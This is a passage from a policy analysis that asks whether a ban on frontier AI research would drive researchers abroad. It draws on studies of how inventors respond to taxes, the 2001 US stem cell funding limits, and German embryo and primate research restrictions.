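The study's historical cases support the same conclusion. In 1986 the United States cut its top tax rate from 50 to 28 percent. Annual growth in the number of foreign superstar inventors there rose from 6.8 to 16.4 percent, while growth in a lower-ranked group of foreign inventors hardly changed. The collapse of the Soviet Union shows that restrictions on people's movement can cancel the effect of money. Before 1991, the number of top inventors of Russian ethnicity in a country had no clear relationship with its tax rate. Once Russians were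 free to leave, the elasticity was about 1.15.

### Why foreigners respond more than natives

The contrast between 0.03 and 1 looks like proof that foreigners care far more about money, but much of it is arithmetic. In the study's model, the response of each person to a one percent change in kept income is

α × (1 − *P*),

where *P* is the probability that the person would live in the country anyway and α measures how strongly money affects the choice. The main estimates put α at about 1.24 for superstars, and the model assumes that it is the same for natives and foreigners. A native with a 97.5 percent chance of living at home has an elasticity of 1.24 × 0.025, or 0.03. A foreigner with a 2 percent chance of living in that same country has an elasticity of 1.24 × 0.98, or about 1.2.

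The size of each group explains the result. If a tax cut persuades ten natives to stay and ten foreigners to come, that may be 1 percent of a thousand natives but 25 percent of forty foreigners. Foreigners may also have weaker ties to the country and a home to return to, but the difference between the two elasticities does not prove that foreigners value money more.

From 1991, Denmark let newly arrived foreigners with very high earnings pay a flat 30 percent tax for up to three years, when the ordinary top rate was 68 percent. *Taxation and Migration*, a review by Kleven, Landais and colleagues (2020), reports that the number of foreigners above the earnings threshold more than doubled compared with the number just below it. The elasticity was about 1.6. Danes who had lived abroad for at least three years could also use the scheme, but their elasticity was only 0.02. That figure is measured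 relative to all high-earning Danes, so it would be small even if a fair number had come home. Even so, it gives a government little reason to expect that higher pay alone would bring back a large share of its emigrants.

### Star scientists in US states

Money should affect moves between American states more than moves between countries, because moving between states requires no visa or new language, and a large company may have offices in both places. Moretti and Wilson (2017) studied moves between states in *The Effect of State Taxes on the Geographical Location of Top Earners*. They defined star scientists as those in the top 5 percent by number of patents over the previous ten years, and tracked their moves through the home addresses on patents filed between 1976 and 2010. For each pair of states, they compared changes in migration with changes in the tax difference, so that permanent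 attractions of a state such as California could not distort the result.

Moretti and Wilson found an elasticity of 1.8 for the *flow* of people moving each year, whereas the international elasticities above describe the *stock* of people living in a country. If after-tax income in Texas rises by 1 percent relative to New York, the yearly flow of scientists from New York to Texas eventually rises by 1.8 percent. Since few people move in any year, the effect on the stock is smaller. They estimate that a 1 percent rise in after-tax income increases a state's stock of star scientists by 0.4 percent a year. When New York cut its tax rate for top earners from 7.5 to 6.85 percent in 2006, the expected gain was about three star scientists a year, or 30 over a decade.

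A fairer comparison between states and countries uses stocks for both. Kleven and colleagues cite a 2018 study of twentieth-century American inventors that found elasticities of 0.11 for inventors in their own state and 1.23 for those from elsewhere. Both are somewhat higher than the international figures of 0.03 and 1.

Moretti and Wilson also found that personal taxes affected scientists who worked for companies but not those at universities, perhaps because academics care more about colleagues and prestige. Most researchers who train frontier models work for companies, so they may respond more to pay than the academics who answer most surveys about leaving.

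### The pay gap under a ban

Most researchers could change topic under a ban, so their financial incentive to leave is the difference between the take-home pay they could earn from frontier work abroad and from permitted AI work at home.

In a hypothetical case, a researcher could keep $750,000 a year after tax in a frontier job abroad, or $600,000 in permitted AI work at home. Moving would gain the researcher $150,000 a year, or 25 percent. Comparing the foreign job with no job would overstate the gain fivefold. If the ban lasted two years, the researcher would gain $300,000 before moving costs, but a partner giving up a job that paid $150,000 a year after tax would cancel that gain.

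Suppose this researcher also kept $750,000 at home before the ban, which has since cut that income by 20 percent. The American elasticities would then imply that the number of foreign researchers falls by about 19 percent and the number of natives by 0.06 percent. About 1,300 of the 2,000 restricted people in the earlier invented example would be foreign if the group resembled the 2025 conference authors. The country would end up with about 250 fewer foreign researchers and would lose less than one American.

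The number of foreigners in this calculation depends on how "foreigner" is defined. Akcigit and colleagues did not know most inventors' nationality, so they treated the country where each person first appeared in the patent records as home. A student from China who came to Stanford and first patented there would count as American. Many foreign researchers at frontier laboratories also came as students. If all 1,300 responded as "natives" in this sense, the predicted loss would fall from about 250 people to one. The elasticity for foreigners also reflects both departures and decisions not to come, so some of the 250 might be people who would never have arrived.

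An ordinary Chinese package of 2 to 3 million yuan is worth less than the $600,000 in the example, even before tax, so only researchers whom Chinese companies placed in the higher tiers would gain financially by moving to China. Gulf states that charge no income tax would be more attractive to a German than to an American, because the United States taxes its citizens wherever they live. Once the ban began, thousands of people looking for permitted work could push down salaries at home, but foreign laboratories with many new applicants might not need to offer much.

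### Unvested shares

AI companies pay much of their compensation in shares that *vest*, meaning employees receive them in stages over several years and lose the rest if they leave early. Some of Meta's grants take longer than the usual four years to vest. A company that wants to hire someone with unvested shares often has to replace them. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*, also from DeepLearning.AI, reports that offers in the 2025 contest included compensation for this loss.

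If the researcher in the example has $2 million in unvested shares and can keep them by doing permitted work for the same company, leaving would cost more than 13 years of the extra pay abroad. But a ban could destroy most of the shares' value. If their price fell by nine-tenths, the remaining $200,000 would equal only 16 months of the extra pay. Employees whose shares have lost most of their value are much easier to recruit, even for a foreign laboratory that has not raised its offer.

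This effect would be strongest at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, whose value depends on frontier AI. Google and Meta earn most of their money from advertising, so their shares would probably keep much more of their value, and their researchers would have more reason to stay and change topic. Fortune noted in January 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were discussing public offerings, and Anthropic filed for one in October. Employees who have already become rich by selling shares can afford to move, wait or retire, and another $150,000 a year may hardly affect their choice.

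### Limits of the tax estimates

Elasticities describe how migration responds to changes in after-tax income when the job remains available, but a ban removes the job. If we treated a ban as a 100 percent fall in frontier income at home, the American elasticities would imply that 97 percent of foreign researchers would leave and 99.7 percent of natives would stay. There is no reason to believe either number, because nobody estimated the elasticities from changes of that kind.

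The largest changes in these studies were tax cuts that attracted foreigners. A ban would impose a loss on people who already live in the country, own houses there and have children in its schools. They may respond less than people deciding whether to come. But people whose jobs have just ended must look for work anyway, which could make them more willing to move than people whose taxes have risen. The international estimates also end in 2000 and leave out China and India, where many of today's researchers could return.

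Kleven and colleagues warn that mobility elasticities are not fixed and may not apply to other occupations or countries. The Danish scheme offered the same tax cut to everyone above the threshold, but the number of eligible foreigners rose more than fivefold in sports and entertainment and less than doubled in all other industries. AI researchers could resemble footballers, who have short careers at very high pay and can do the same job in any country, but unlike footballers, they need data centers for their work.

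## The 2001 US limits on funding for embryonic stem cell research

Tax studies measure how people respond to modest changes in pay, but they don't show how scientists respond when a government restricts their research. The best-documented American case of such a restriction is President George W. Bush's August 2001 limit on federal funding for human embryonic stem cell research. Many people expected American biologists to leave the country, and a few did. Researchers have since counted job offers, moves and publications to find out whether many more left and how much research the country lost.

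### What the policy prohibited

Embryonic stem cells can keep dividing and can turn into any of the body's 200 or more cell types, so biologists hope to grow replacement tissue from them. James Thomson's laboratory at the University of Wisconsin first isolated the human cells in 1998. Obtaining them normally means destroying an embryo a few days old. A laboratory can then grow the cells as a *line* and send samples to others without using more embryos.

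Every year since 1996, Congress has barred the federal health department from paying for research that creates or destroys human embryos, so Thomson worked with money from Geron, a Californian biotechnology company. The Clinton administration partly got around the ban in August 2000 with guidelines that let federal money pay for research on lines that others had made privately, but not for making lines. Levine (2006), in *Policy Considerations for States Supporting Stem Cell Research*, recounts that the National Institutes of Health began accepting applications at once and planned to meet on April 25, 2001 to review them. The agency cancelled the meeting days beforehand because the new Bush administration was reviewing the guidelines.

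Bush announced his own rule on August 9. Scientists could use federal money to study stem cell lines that already existed, "where the life and death decision has already been made", as the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2001) quotes him. They could not use it to make new lines or to study any line made after that day, even one made with private money. The White House counted more than 60 existing lines. Five years later the government's approved list had only 21, and scientists had started all of them on mouse cells, an outdated method that complicated any use in patients.

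The 2001 policy limited federal funding but, as Furman, Murray and Stern (2012) point out in *Growing Stem Cells*, placed no restrictions on private, state or local money. In practice, such money was awkward to use because anyone who also held federal grants had to keep federally funded work and ineligible stem cell work in physically and organizationally separate laboratories.

The policy was generous in that it gave the field its first federal money under Bush, since Clinton's officials had invited applications but never awarded a grant. The money reached scientists in June 2002, according to Times Higher Education's *Stem-cell exile raises hopes* (2002). By 2005 the government was spending about $24 million a year on human embryonic stem cells. American biologists had lost funding they had been expecting for about a year, which is a milder shock than losing grants they already held, as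 many scientists did in 2025.

Congress voted in 2006 to allow funding for newer stem cell lines, but Bush vetoed the bill. The cut-off date applied until March 9, 2009, when the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13505* removed it. The University of Nebraska Medical Center notes that scientists still could not use federal funds to create or destroy embryos.

Some states set stricter limits than the federal government. Louisiana, for example, banned the work itself by outlawing the destruction of embryos for any purpose, though a researcher could avoid the ban by moving to another state.

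### Roger Pedersen's move to Cambridge

In July 2001, before Bush's decision, Roger Pedersen, a leading stem cell researcher at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), announced that he would move to the University of Cambridge in September. His departure did more than any other to start talk of a brain drain. He wanted to continue his research "with public support", according to Times Higher Education's *US fears brain drain to UK* (2001).

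*A refreshing change of climate* (Manier, 2007) reports that Pedersen had been the first American to apply for federal money to work on these cells. On April 12, 2001, the National Institutes of Health telephoned to say that it had suspended his application. A University of California grant, matched by Geron, still paid for all his stem cell research, and he told Vaughan (2012) that it was adequate. But he worried that Geron might lose interest, and he had seen his father's sawmill close after its main customer went out of business. He and UCSF had also halted some work in his laboratory, because federal rules left it unclear whether a university that took federal money for overhead could host privately funded embryo research on campus.

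Pedersen had spent a short sabbatical at Cambridge in the fall of 2000, while Parliament was debating whether to allow more research on embryos. When he asked Keith Peters, the head of the clinical school, whether he could do anything to help, Peters replied, "You could come here." After the call from Washington, Pedersen contacted Cambridge again. Britain's Medical Research Council arranged a fast grant under a scheme that offered up to £1 million without a detailed research proposal, though his own pay fell by about half.

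Pedersen's case is good evidence that funding problems can make a prominent scientist emigrate. He gave that reason at the time, the dates fit, and he accepted a large pay cut. But he was responding to the suspended application and the prospect of depending on one company. Under the August rule, he could have applied again for federal money to work on existing lines.

Within a year of Pedersen's arrival in Cambridge, 25 research groups with £30 million in combined funding had joined a new stem cell consortium, which later grew into the Cambridge Stem Cell Institute. It is hard to say how much of this would have happened without him. Pedersen was happy to be the speck around which everything was crystallising, but remarked that "Crystals don't form in distilled water." Martin Evans had helped discover mouse embryonic stem cells in Cambridge two decades earlier, and the Medical Research Council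 was already planning a national stem cell bank.

The expected large-scale emigration did not happen. A year after the move, Times Higher Education found no rush to Britain. In 2007 Manier concluded that Bush's policy had never driven away much American talent. By then Pedersen was trying to recruit Americans but attracting few. He often competed for them with Harvard, which had a large privately funded program, and with universities in California.

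Pedersen thought the larger loss was an "invisible brain drain". Many young researchers had told him that they chose a less controversial field because this one looked so uncertain after 2001. Rex Chisholm, who directed a genetics center at Northwestern University, told The Daily Northwestern in 2002 that he did not expect a mass exodus but worried that students from China might stop coming if American laboratories could not do certain kinds of research. A count of emigrants would include neither group. Pedersen returned to the United States in 2018, according to the Cambridge Stem Cell Institute's *Announcement of Roger Pedersen*.

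### Neal Copeland and Nancy Jenkins in Singapore

The other well-known departure is weaker evidence. Neal Copeland and Nancy Jenkins, a married couple, moved to Singapore in 2006 after about 20 years at the National Cancer Institute in Maryland. In *Science Haven in Singapore*, Arnold (2006) presented them as part of a growing number of top scientists who had left because of Bush's stem cell policy.

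Their own reasons were more mixed. They told Reuters that they disliked the limits on stem cell funding, shrinking grants and new curbs on outside consulting, according to California Stem Cell Report's *Why Whales Migrate* (2006). Copeland later told Vanderbilt University Medical Center that the main reason was perhaps the growing bureaucracy at the National Cancer Institute, followed by budgets that arrived six months into the year with cuts. He did not mention stem cell rules in that account.

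The couple studied cancer in mice, and their colony of 20,000 animals cost about $1 million a year to keep. Bush's rule covered only human embryonic cells, so it did not block federal funding for mice and probably did not restrict the couple's main work at all.

Their case is better evidence of competition between funders. They had favored Stanford, which stood to benefit from a large new state program for stem cell research, but lawsuits were holding up the money. They said they would have moved to California if the funds had been available. Singapore could pay immediately, and Copeland told Reuters that they did not want to spend the rest of their lives writing grants.

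Some of the scientists Singapore attracted later left. Alan Colman, who had helped clone Dolly the sheep, took a post at King's College London while keeping a role in Singapore. The Scientist's *Singapore loses star stem cell scientist* described his departure as the third by a top stem cell scientist in six months. Copeland returned to the United States in 2011 to direct a cancer research program in Texas, according to Houston Methodist.

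A scientist could also avoid the federal limit without emigrating. Mahendra Rao headed the stem cell group at the National Institute on Aging, a federal laboratory. He resigned to join Invitrogen, an American company, and called the ban on funding new lines a formidable barrier to his research, Pallarito reported in *NIH stem cell chief resigns*.

### Job offers and plans to leave

Aaron Levine, then a doctoral student at Princeton, surveyed two groups to find out whether stem cell researchers left more often than other researchers, which anecdotes about famous scientists cannot show. In September and October 2005 he wrote to 1,033 stem cell scientists at American universities and nonprofit institutes, and 365 gave usable answers. In January 2006 he put similar questions to a comparison group, made up of members of two biomedical societies who did not work with stem cells, and received 1,029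 usable answers.

Levine reported the results on job offers in *Research policy and the mobility of US stem cell scientists* (2006), and California Stem Cell Report's *Hard Data* (2006) quotes the main figures. Heads of stem cell laboratories were 1.6 times as likely as other laboratory heads to have received a job offer in the past year, and 5.3 times as likely to have received one from abroad. About 12 percent had offers from both abroad and the United States. Among stem cell scientists of all ranks, nearly 34 percent of job offers were for positions in California, versus 11 percent in the comparison group.

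Too few people had foreign offers to support firm conclusions. About 208 laboratory heads answered the stem cell survey, so 12 percent is roughly 25 people. The comparison group would have had about 14 out of 900. A few more or fewer replies from people with foreign offers would change the ratio considerably, and people thinking of leaving may have been more willing to reply.

Stem cell scientists would probably have received more job offers than other scientists under any federal policy, because the field was fashionable in 2005 and universities in many countries were building new centers for it. Levine had no survey from before 2001 for comparison, and he did not follow the respondents to see who accepted their offers.

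His second paper reports what the same people planned to do:

| | Stem cell scientists | Other biomedical scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory heads likely to leave their institution within three to four years | 34% | 21% |
| Postdocs and graduate students likely to leave their institution in that time | 73% | 79% |
| Postdocs and graduate students who would prefer to move to another country | 21% | 7% |
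| Postdocs and graduate students born outside the United States | 58% | 46% |

Levine attributes the difference in the third row, which looks like the clearest sign of a brain drain, to the larger proportion of foreigners in stem cell research. Many of the people who preferred another country had been born and trained abroad. The larger proportion of foreigners probably explains only part of the difference. If foreign-born researchers in both groups had been equally inclined to leave, it would have raised the figure from 7 percent to about 9, not 21. But only 148 people answered the question, so chance could account for some of the rest.

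State laws had a more visible effect on scientists' plans to move. Levine asked laboratory heads to rate their chance of leaving their institution on a scale from one to ten. Those who worked with human embryonic stem cells, or expected to, rated it 1.2 points higher if they lived in a state that restricted embryo research or cloning, after he adjusted for age, tenure, birthplace and education. Some of these state laws made the research illegal, so this result is the closest the survey comes to measuring the effect of a ban. It does not show that the scientists wanted to leave the country, and 89 percent of the respondents who used or expected to use the cells put California among their three preferred states.

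Levine also asked stem cell scientists to choose their most important reason for moving from a list of eight. Most chose ordinary professional reasons, even though their field had become a national political controversy. Among laboratory heads, 37 percent chose the strength of the network of collaborators at the new institution, and only 15 percent chose state funding for stem cell research. Junior researchers most often chose the availability of tenure.

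### Proposition 71 and actual moves

California had become attractive partly because of Pedersen's departure. According to Vaughan, the fear of losing more scientists like him was a driving force behind Proposition 71. Californians passed this ballot measure in November 2004 by 59 to 41 percent, committing $3 billion to stem cell research over ten years. Lawsuits delayed the money. The state awarded its first grants, worth $12.1 million, in April 2006, and another $151.5 million that August.

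Among human embryonic stem cell researchers who moved to a new city, the proportion who went abroad rose in 2003 and soon fell back, according to publication records from 1998 to 2008. The timing fits a response to the 2001 policy, since finding a job abroad and publishing from it takes a year or two. The rise was not statistically significant when compared with the moves of life scientists who never worked on stem cells, but it stands out more against those of researchers who used other stem cells.

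The effect of California's measure is clearer. Of the embryonic stem cell researchers who moved from elsewhere, 5 percent chose California in 2003 and 12 percent in 2006. The share later fell to about 7 percent, the usual level for life scientists. Researchers already in California also became less likely to leave. Most of the money had not yet arrived, so the promise of funding seems to have been enough to influence some researchers' decisions. Moves abroad became less common at about the same time, which suggests that California attracted some scientists who would otherwise have emigrated, but the numbers are too small to establish this.

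These percentages cover only scientists who moved, and most scientists do not move in any given year, so they do not measure how many researchers left the country. They also depend on who counts as a stem cell researcher, which can be determined from the records only by published papers. The group therefore includes a young biologist who moved to Britain and published there, but may miss one who gave up on the field in 2001 and switched to mouse cells. This should make emigration look more common than it was among everyone who wanted to do the research, yet the records show only a brief and uncertain rise.

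### How much research the United States lost

A country can lose research even if all its researchers stay. Furman and colleagues estimated the size of this loss in the United States by tracing the work that followed the field's founding papers.

They began with 16 important papers on human embryonic stem cells listed in a June 2001 government report. Almost anyone who continued this research would cite at least one of them, so new citations indicate how much follow-on research scientists are doing. They compared these with 51 founding papers on RNA interference, a method of switching off genes. That field also grew quickly after a US discovery in 1998, but no government restricted it.

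The calculation compares American and foreign follow-on papers in stem cell research and RNA interference, before and after the policy. Suppose that before 2001 Americans and foreigners each published 100 follow-on papers a year in each field, and that later Americans publish 150 a year on RNA interference and foreigners 200. If stem cell research had followed the same pattern, it would have 150 American papers for every 200 foreign ones. If it has only 90 for every 200, the American shortfall is 40 percent. A general decline in the American share of world science would affect both fields and so cancel out.

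By this method, American research on human embryonic stem cells after the policy was 35 to 40 percent below the expected level. The shortfall was 59 percent in 2002 and 2003 and averaged 29 percent from 2004 to 2007. By 2007 it was too small to distinguish from zero.

The estimate for 2001 is hard to explain. American output that year was already about half the expected level, but papers appear six months to a year after a project starts, so the August decision can have affected few of them. Furman and colleagues think uncertainty around the 2000 election discouraged scientists, which is possible. But many of the 2001 papers must have come from projects that began in 2000, when the Clinton administration was moving to allow federal funding, so part of the early shortfall may have had another cause.

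Scientists at the richest universities recovered first. At the 25 top-ranked American universities, output fell short of the expected level by about 33 percent on average and had nearly returned to that level after 2003. Elsewhere in the country, the average shortfall was 46 percent and lasted longer. Harvard founded a stem cell institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006, and several of its professors ran separate laboratories to keep this work apart from their federal grants. Less famous universities could not easily do the same. State governments helped little at first. New Jersey was the first state to award research grants, in December 2005, after the recovery had begun.

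Americans could also get around the limit by working with foreign partners. Papers that Americans wrote with foreign co-authors fell behind only in 2001, while papers by Americans alone fell the most. For example, a biologist in Chicago could analyze approved cells while a colleague in Israel worked with newer ones. This was legal under a funding limit, and it let Americans take part in research abroad without moving there.

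### A 34 percent share of world research

Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, reached a more cheerful conclusion. They identified 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells published from 1999 to 2010 and recorded the countries where the authors worked. If the federal policy had damaged American research, the American share of these papers should be lower than in similar fields without restrictions. It was not:

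| Authors' location | Human embryonic stem cells | Other stem cells | RNA interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 34% | 29% | 34% |
| Countries with flexible rules | 54% | 43% | 37% |
| Countries with strict rules | 11% | 28% | 25% |
| United Kingdom (flexible) | 8% | 6% | 6% |
| Israel (flexible) | 4% | 1% | 1% |
| Singapore (flexible) | 4% | 1% | 1% |
| China (flexible) | 6% | 11% | 13% |
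| Germany (strict) | 4% | 8% | 7% |
| Japan (strict) | 4% | 9% | 10% |

As a group, countries with strict rules had a share of embryonic stem cell papers less than half their share of papers in the other fields. These countries typically made the research illegal, as Germany largely did, so their rules were closer to a ban than the American funding limit was, and research at home fell much further.

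But the table shows where scientists published, not whether they moved. A German biologist who switched to mouse cells and one who emigrated to Sweden would reduce Germany's share equally. Vakili and colleagues also had to use judgment in classifying countries as strict or flexible, and they gave each country one label for the whole period even though some changed their rules. Countries whose voters objected to embryo research may already have had fewer scientists who wanted to do it.

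Flexible rules were not enough to attract embryonic stem cell research. China allowed it but had a much smaller share of it than of the comparison fields. Israel and Singapore gained the most relative to their size, but both had a head start. Israeli scientists had worked with Thomson, and a researcher in Singapore had worked with one of the leading Australian groups. People whom Dominique McMahon interviewed in China, India and Brazil for a doctoral thesis said that American reluctance had made the field strategically attractive. A restriction in one country can lead others to invest even if no researchers move.

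Within the United States, the research became concentrated in a few states. California produced 30 percent of American publications in the field and Massachusetts 12 percent. From about 2007, output grew quickly in the states that had started funding the research early and declined in those that never funded it. States provided about $250 million for the field in 2007, nearly three times what the National Institutes of Health spent on it the following year.

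The policy reduced the work it targeted. Vakili and colleagues cite a study by Moon and Cho, which found that Americans did about 6 percent less work on making new stem cell lines, relative to their performance in the rest of the field. Such work made up less than a tenth of the field's papers, so the decline hardly affected the total.

### Why the two studies disagree

Both teams found that American research lagged at first and later caught up. They reached different conclusions mainly because they covered different periods. Only 42 papers on human embryonic stem cells appeared in the five years after Thomson's discovery, out of 1,847 by 2010. If Americans would have been expected to write a third of those 42 but wrote none, the United States would have lost 14 papers, lowering its share for the whole period by less than one percentage point. Even a complete collapse in American research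 in the early years could therefore fail to show up in Vakili and colleagues' overall comparison.

Earlier research mostly covered the years when the United States did badly in this field. In *An international gap in human ES cell research*, Owen-Smith and McCormick (2006) examined papers up to the end of 2004 and warned that the country was falling behind. They also found that new American teams were still entering the field, a reason for optimism that later proved justified. Of the 74 institutions that published their first paper on these cells in 2003 or 2004, 32 were American.

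The teams also counted different things. Furman and colleagues counted every paper that cited the founding work, including reviews and research on related cells, so their count is a loose measure of laboratory work on human embryonic stem cells. Owen-Smith and McCormick searched a citation database for papers in the field and found 1,392, of which only 132 reported experiments that used or made the cells. Citation counts can also miss scientists who build on newer discoveries and no longer cite the founding work.

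The result also depends on the comparison group. When Furman and colleagues compared human embryonic stem cell research with other stem cell research instead of with RNA interference research, the American shortfall was significant only in 2002 and 2003. They distrust this comparison because scientists could easily switch from one kind of stem cell to the other. But if many Americans had switched, American output on other stem cells would have risen, making the shortfall on embryonic cells look larger, whereas it looked smaller. The controversy may have hurt American stem cell research of every kind, or other countries may have been catching up in the whole field for unrelated reasons. In the second case, the estimate of 35 to 40 percent is too high.

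How the two studies counted international papers explains little of their disagreement. Vakili and colleagues credited every country on a paper, which raises the American share because almost 30 percent of American papers had foreign co-authors. Furman and colleagues mainly used the address of one lead author, but their results hardly changed when they counted any paper with an American address as American.

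American scientists probably lost two or three years in a field that was still very small, then made up most of the loss once they found other funding. Nobody has shown that emigration caused much of the early shortfall, which could have come entirely from scientists who stayed but changed topics or postponed their work.

### Why few researchers left

American stem cell scientists had less reason to leave than the public debate suggested. As late as 2004, most papers worldwide relied on lines that the US government had approved, although laboratories could not yet obtain some of those lines. Owen-Smith and McCormick found that only 19 of the 132 papers they studied used or made unapproved lines. The approved lines later deteriorated and newer ones became more useful, but by then private donors and US states were paying for the work.

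Scientists could also expect the policy to end, because it depended on one president, and by 2007 many of the candidates to succeed him, in both parties, had promised to loosen it. Biologists were also finding substitutes for embryonic stem cells. In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka's laboratory in Kyoto reprogrammed adult mouse cells to behave much like embryonic ones, and the following year it did the same with human cells. Yamanaka found this way to avoid using embryos while working in Japan, which had strict rules on human embryonic stem cells.

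The case is therefore good evidence about a mild funding limit in a rich country with many alternative funders, but weak evidence about a ban on the work. Under a national ban, Harvard's donors and California's voters could not have kept the research going, and Rao could not have continued at an American company. Copeland and Jenkins's move suggests what may happen when an alternative at home fails. They chose Singapore while the courts were blocking California's money, even though federal rules probably did not restrict their research on mice.

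Fewer than 3 percent of researchers on human embryonic stem cells worked for companies, whereas companies employ most of the people who train frontier AI models. A university biologist who wanted to emigrate usually needed a professorship, a grant and new laboratory space, and Pedersen got all of these only because Cambridge and the Medical Research Council made an exceptional effort. Once abroad, however, a biologist could continue the same experiments with cells and equipment that many universities had or could buy.

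Scientists in countries that outlawed embryonic stem cell research are more comparable to AI researchers under a ban, but publication shares alone cannot show whether those scientists emigrated or changed topic.

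## German limits on embryo and primate research

Germany outlawed making embryonic stem cell lines, so its biologists could not turn to private donors as Harvard's professors did. But the main prohibition is older than the field, so it kept most of this research from starting in Germany, whereas a ban on frontier AI would end work already under way.

### The laws of 1990 and 2002

The German Bundestag's *Act for Protection of Embryos* (1990) took effect on January 1, 1991, seven years before Thomson's laboratory isolated human embryonic stem cells. Under the Act, anyone who tries to fertilize an egg for a purpose other than pregnancy can go to prison for up to three years. The Act also prohibits using an existing embryo for any other purpose, which rules out making stem cell lines from it. It did not mention stem cell lines made in other countries.

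In 2000 the German researcher Oliver Brüstle asked the German Research Foundation, a public funder, to fund a project that needed imported stem cells. Taupitz recounts in *The German Stem Cell Act* that politicians asked the foundation to postpone its decision until parliament had reached its own. In January 2002 the Bundestag considered a total ban on imports, case-by-case approval, and a general ban with narrow exceptions. It chose the last, which became the Stem Cell Act and took effect that July.

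The Act prohibited importing or using human embryonic stem cells unless a project met several conditions:

- The line dated from before January 1, 2002, and came from an embryo that a fertility clinic had created for a pregnancy but no longer needed. Nobody had paid for the embryo.
- The research had important aims, the scientists had first gone as far as they could with animals or animal cells, and only human embryonic cells could answer the remaining questions.
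- The Robert Koch Institute, the federal public health agency, approved the import and the use after hearing from an ethics commission.

Importing or using cells without approval carried up to three years in prison or a fine. The cut-off date was meant to prevent German demand from causing embryos to be destroyed abroad. Bush's policy had a similar date, but it did not bind privately funded researchers in the United States.

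The cutoff date became more restrictive as the permitted lines aged. Like the lines on Bush's list, they had first been grown on animal cells, which made them risky to use in patients. Suppliers' contracts usually gave them part ownership of any results, and foreign patents covered most of the likely products, so German companies had little reason to invest. Taupitz concluded that the rule had become almost a complete ban. He was a critic who considered it unconstitutional, but the German Research Foundation also complained of the "increasing isolation of German researchers", according to CORDIS's *German Research Foundation calls for revision of stem cell legislation*.

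### Liability for work abroad

American biologists could get around Bush's rule by working with foreign partners. Biologists in Germany risked prosecution if they did the same, because German criminal law can hold a person liable for contributing from Germany to an act abroad, even if the act is legal there. Helping a foreign laboratory make a new stem cell line was therefore a crime under the Embryo Protection Act. Lawyers disagreed about whether it was also a crime to help a foreign laboratory that only worked with a newer line, because the Stem Cell Act did not specify whether "use" meant only use in Germany.

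A legal study commissioned by the German Research Foundation (DFG) warned that even informal advice by email or telephone to colleagues producing stem cells could lead to prosecution (Stafford, *Germany drafts stem cell plan*). Professors were at particular risk because German law treats them as public officials, for whom the rules on conduct abroad are stricter, so the law came close to binding them wherever they worked. The Scientist's *DFG seeks to clarify stem cell rules* noted that German researchers might find better conditions abroad but should be careful if they held a professorship.

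It was unclear whether emigration solved the problem. Stafford suggested in *Stem cell collaboration illegal* that leaving the country might be the only legal way for a German scientist to produce the cells. But Science|Business' *German researchers call for changes to stem cell law* described an untested legal ambiguity that might expose even those who had left to charges in Germany.

Fear of prosecution affected research even though no convictions are known. Taupitz writes that Germans almost never managed to join international projects, because foreign partners could also be liable if a project used newer cells. Few German researchers obtained European Union money for stem cell work, according to DRZE's *Legal regulation of stem cell research in Germany*.

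Parliament relaxed the law on April 11, 2008, by 346 votes to 228. The amendment moved the cut-off date to May 1, 2007, and limited the Act and its penalties to imports and to cells located in Germany. BioEdge's *Germany liberalises stem cell law* reported that about 500 lines were now open to German scientists, up from 40. It remained a crime to make a line in Germany, and also to help from Germany to make one abroad, because the amendment did not change the Embryo Protection Act. After a six-year wait, scientists in Germany had better cells and less legal risk in collaborations, but still less freedom than their British colleagues.

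### What German stem cell researchers did

There is little evidence on how many researchers left, and the accounts that describe an exodus give no numbers. Science|Business wrote that the law had prompted "many researchers" to move overseas. DW's *German Scientists Go Abroad to Pursue Stem Cell Research* (2006) also described many departures but named only one person who had left.

Karim Nayernia, an Iranian-born German biologist known for producing sperm in infertile mice from embryonic cells, had moved to Newcastle University in England. He complained of overwhelming paperwork and of a double standard that let fertility clinics destroy embryos but barred scientists from using them. Both the prohibitions and the burden of getting permission for legal work seem to have mattered to him.

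Jürgen Hescheler, a stem cell biologist at the University of Cologne, told DW that young people were leaving for England, Sweden, the United States, Singapore, India and even China. In The Scientist's *German minister rebukes stem cell research*, he said that he and other established researchers would probably stay and concentrate on basic research, but that many younger people in his laboratory were looking for jobs abroad. Hescheler was campaigning to change the law and had helped found a society to do so. He was also mostly describing plans to leave rather than actual moves, and many young German scientists spend a few years abroad regardless of the law.

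The difference he described between older and younger scientists is still plausible, because students had to find a new job anyway. A professor with a permanent post could continue with animal cells or adult stem cells, and had more to lose if prosecuted.

There is slightly better evidence that scientists changed topic. In November 2006 the German Research Foundation said it knew of scientists, without saying how many, who had deliberately avoided or left the field because they saw few prospects and because others in Germany often disparaged the work. Germany's share of the world's papers on the subject up to 2010 was about half its share in the comparison fields. That is a large shortfall, though the foundation was probably exaggerating when it described Germans as virtually absent from these publications.

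Most of that shortfall may be due to researchers avoiding the field. Hescheler said that Germany had been among the forerunners fifteen years earlier, but he must have been thinking of animal cells, because nobody had human embryonic stem cells in 1991. Few Germans had built careers on human cells that they could continue abroad. The lack of a visible exodus is therefore only weak evidence that AI researchers would stay under a ban.

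### The campaign against Nikos Logothetis

The Greek neuroscientist Nikos Logothetis had an established career in Germany, where he became a director at the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics in Tübingen in 1996. He is best known for showing how the signal in functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), the standard method of imaging brain activity, relates to the activity of nerve cells. He showed this by scanning monkeys while recording from electrodes in their brains.

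In 2014 the animal rights group SOKO Tierschutz got one of its people a job as a caretaker in Logothetis's laboratory. The infiltrator secretly filmed about 100 hours of work over six months, according to The Economist's *Attitudes towards experimenting on monkeys are diverging*. German television broadcast some of the footage, including a monkey vomiting after an apparent injury from the electrodes. About 800 people demonstrated outside the laboratory, and Logothetis and his family received death threats.

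On April 30, 2015, the institute announced that Logothetis would stop experimenting on primates and work only with rodents. Prosecutors had opened an investigation in January but had not charged anyone. DW reported that the institute cited the stress of the scandal, while Logothetis partly blamed a lack of support from his institution, according to Research Professional News. More than 2,000 scientists signed a declaration of solidarity within 48 hours, according to the University of Tübingen's *Solidarity with Neuroscientist Professor Nikos* (2015), but he did not reverse the decision.

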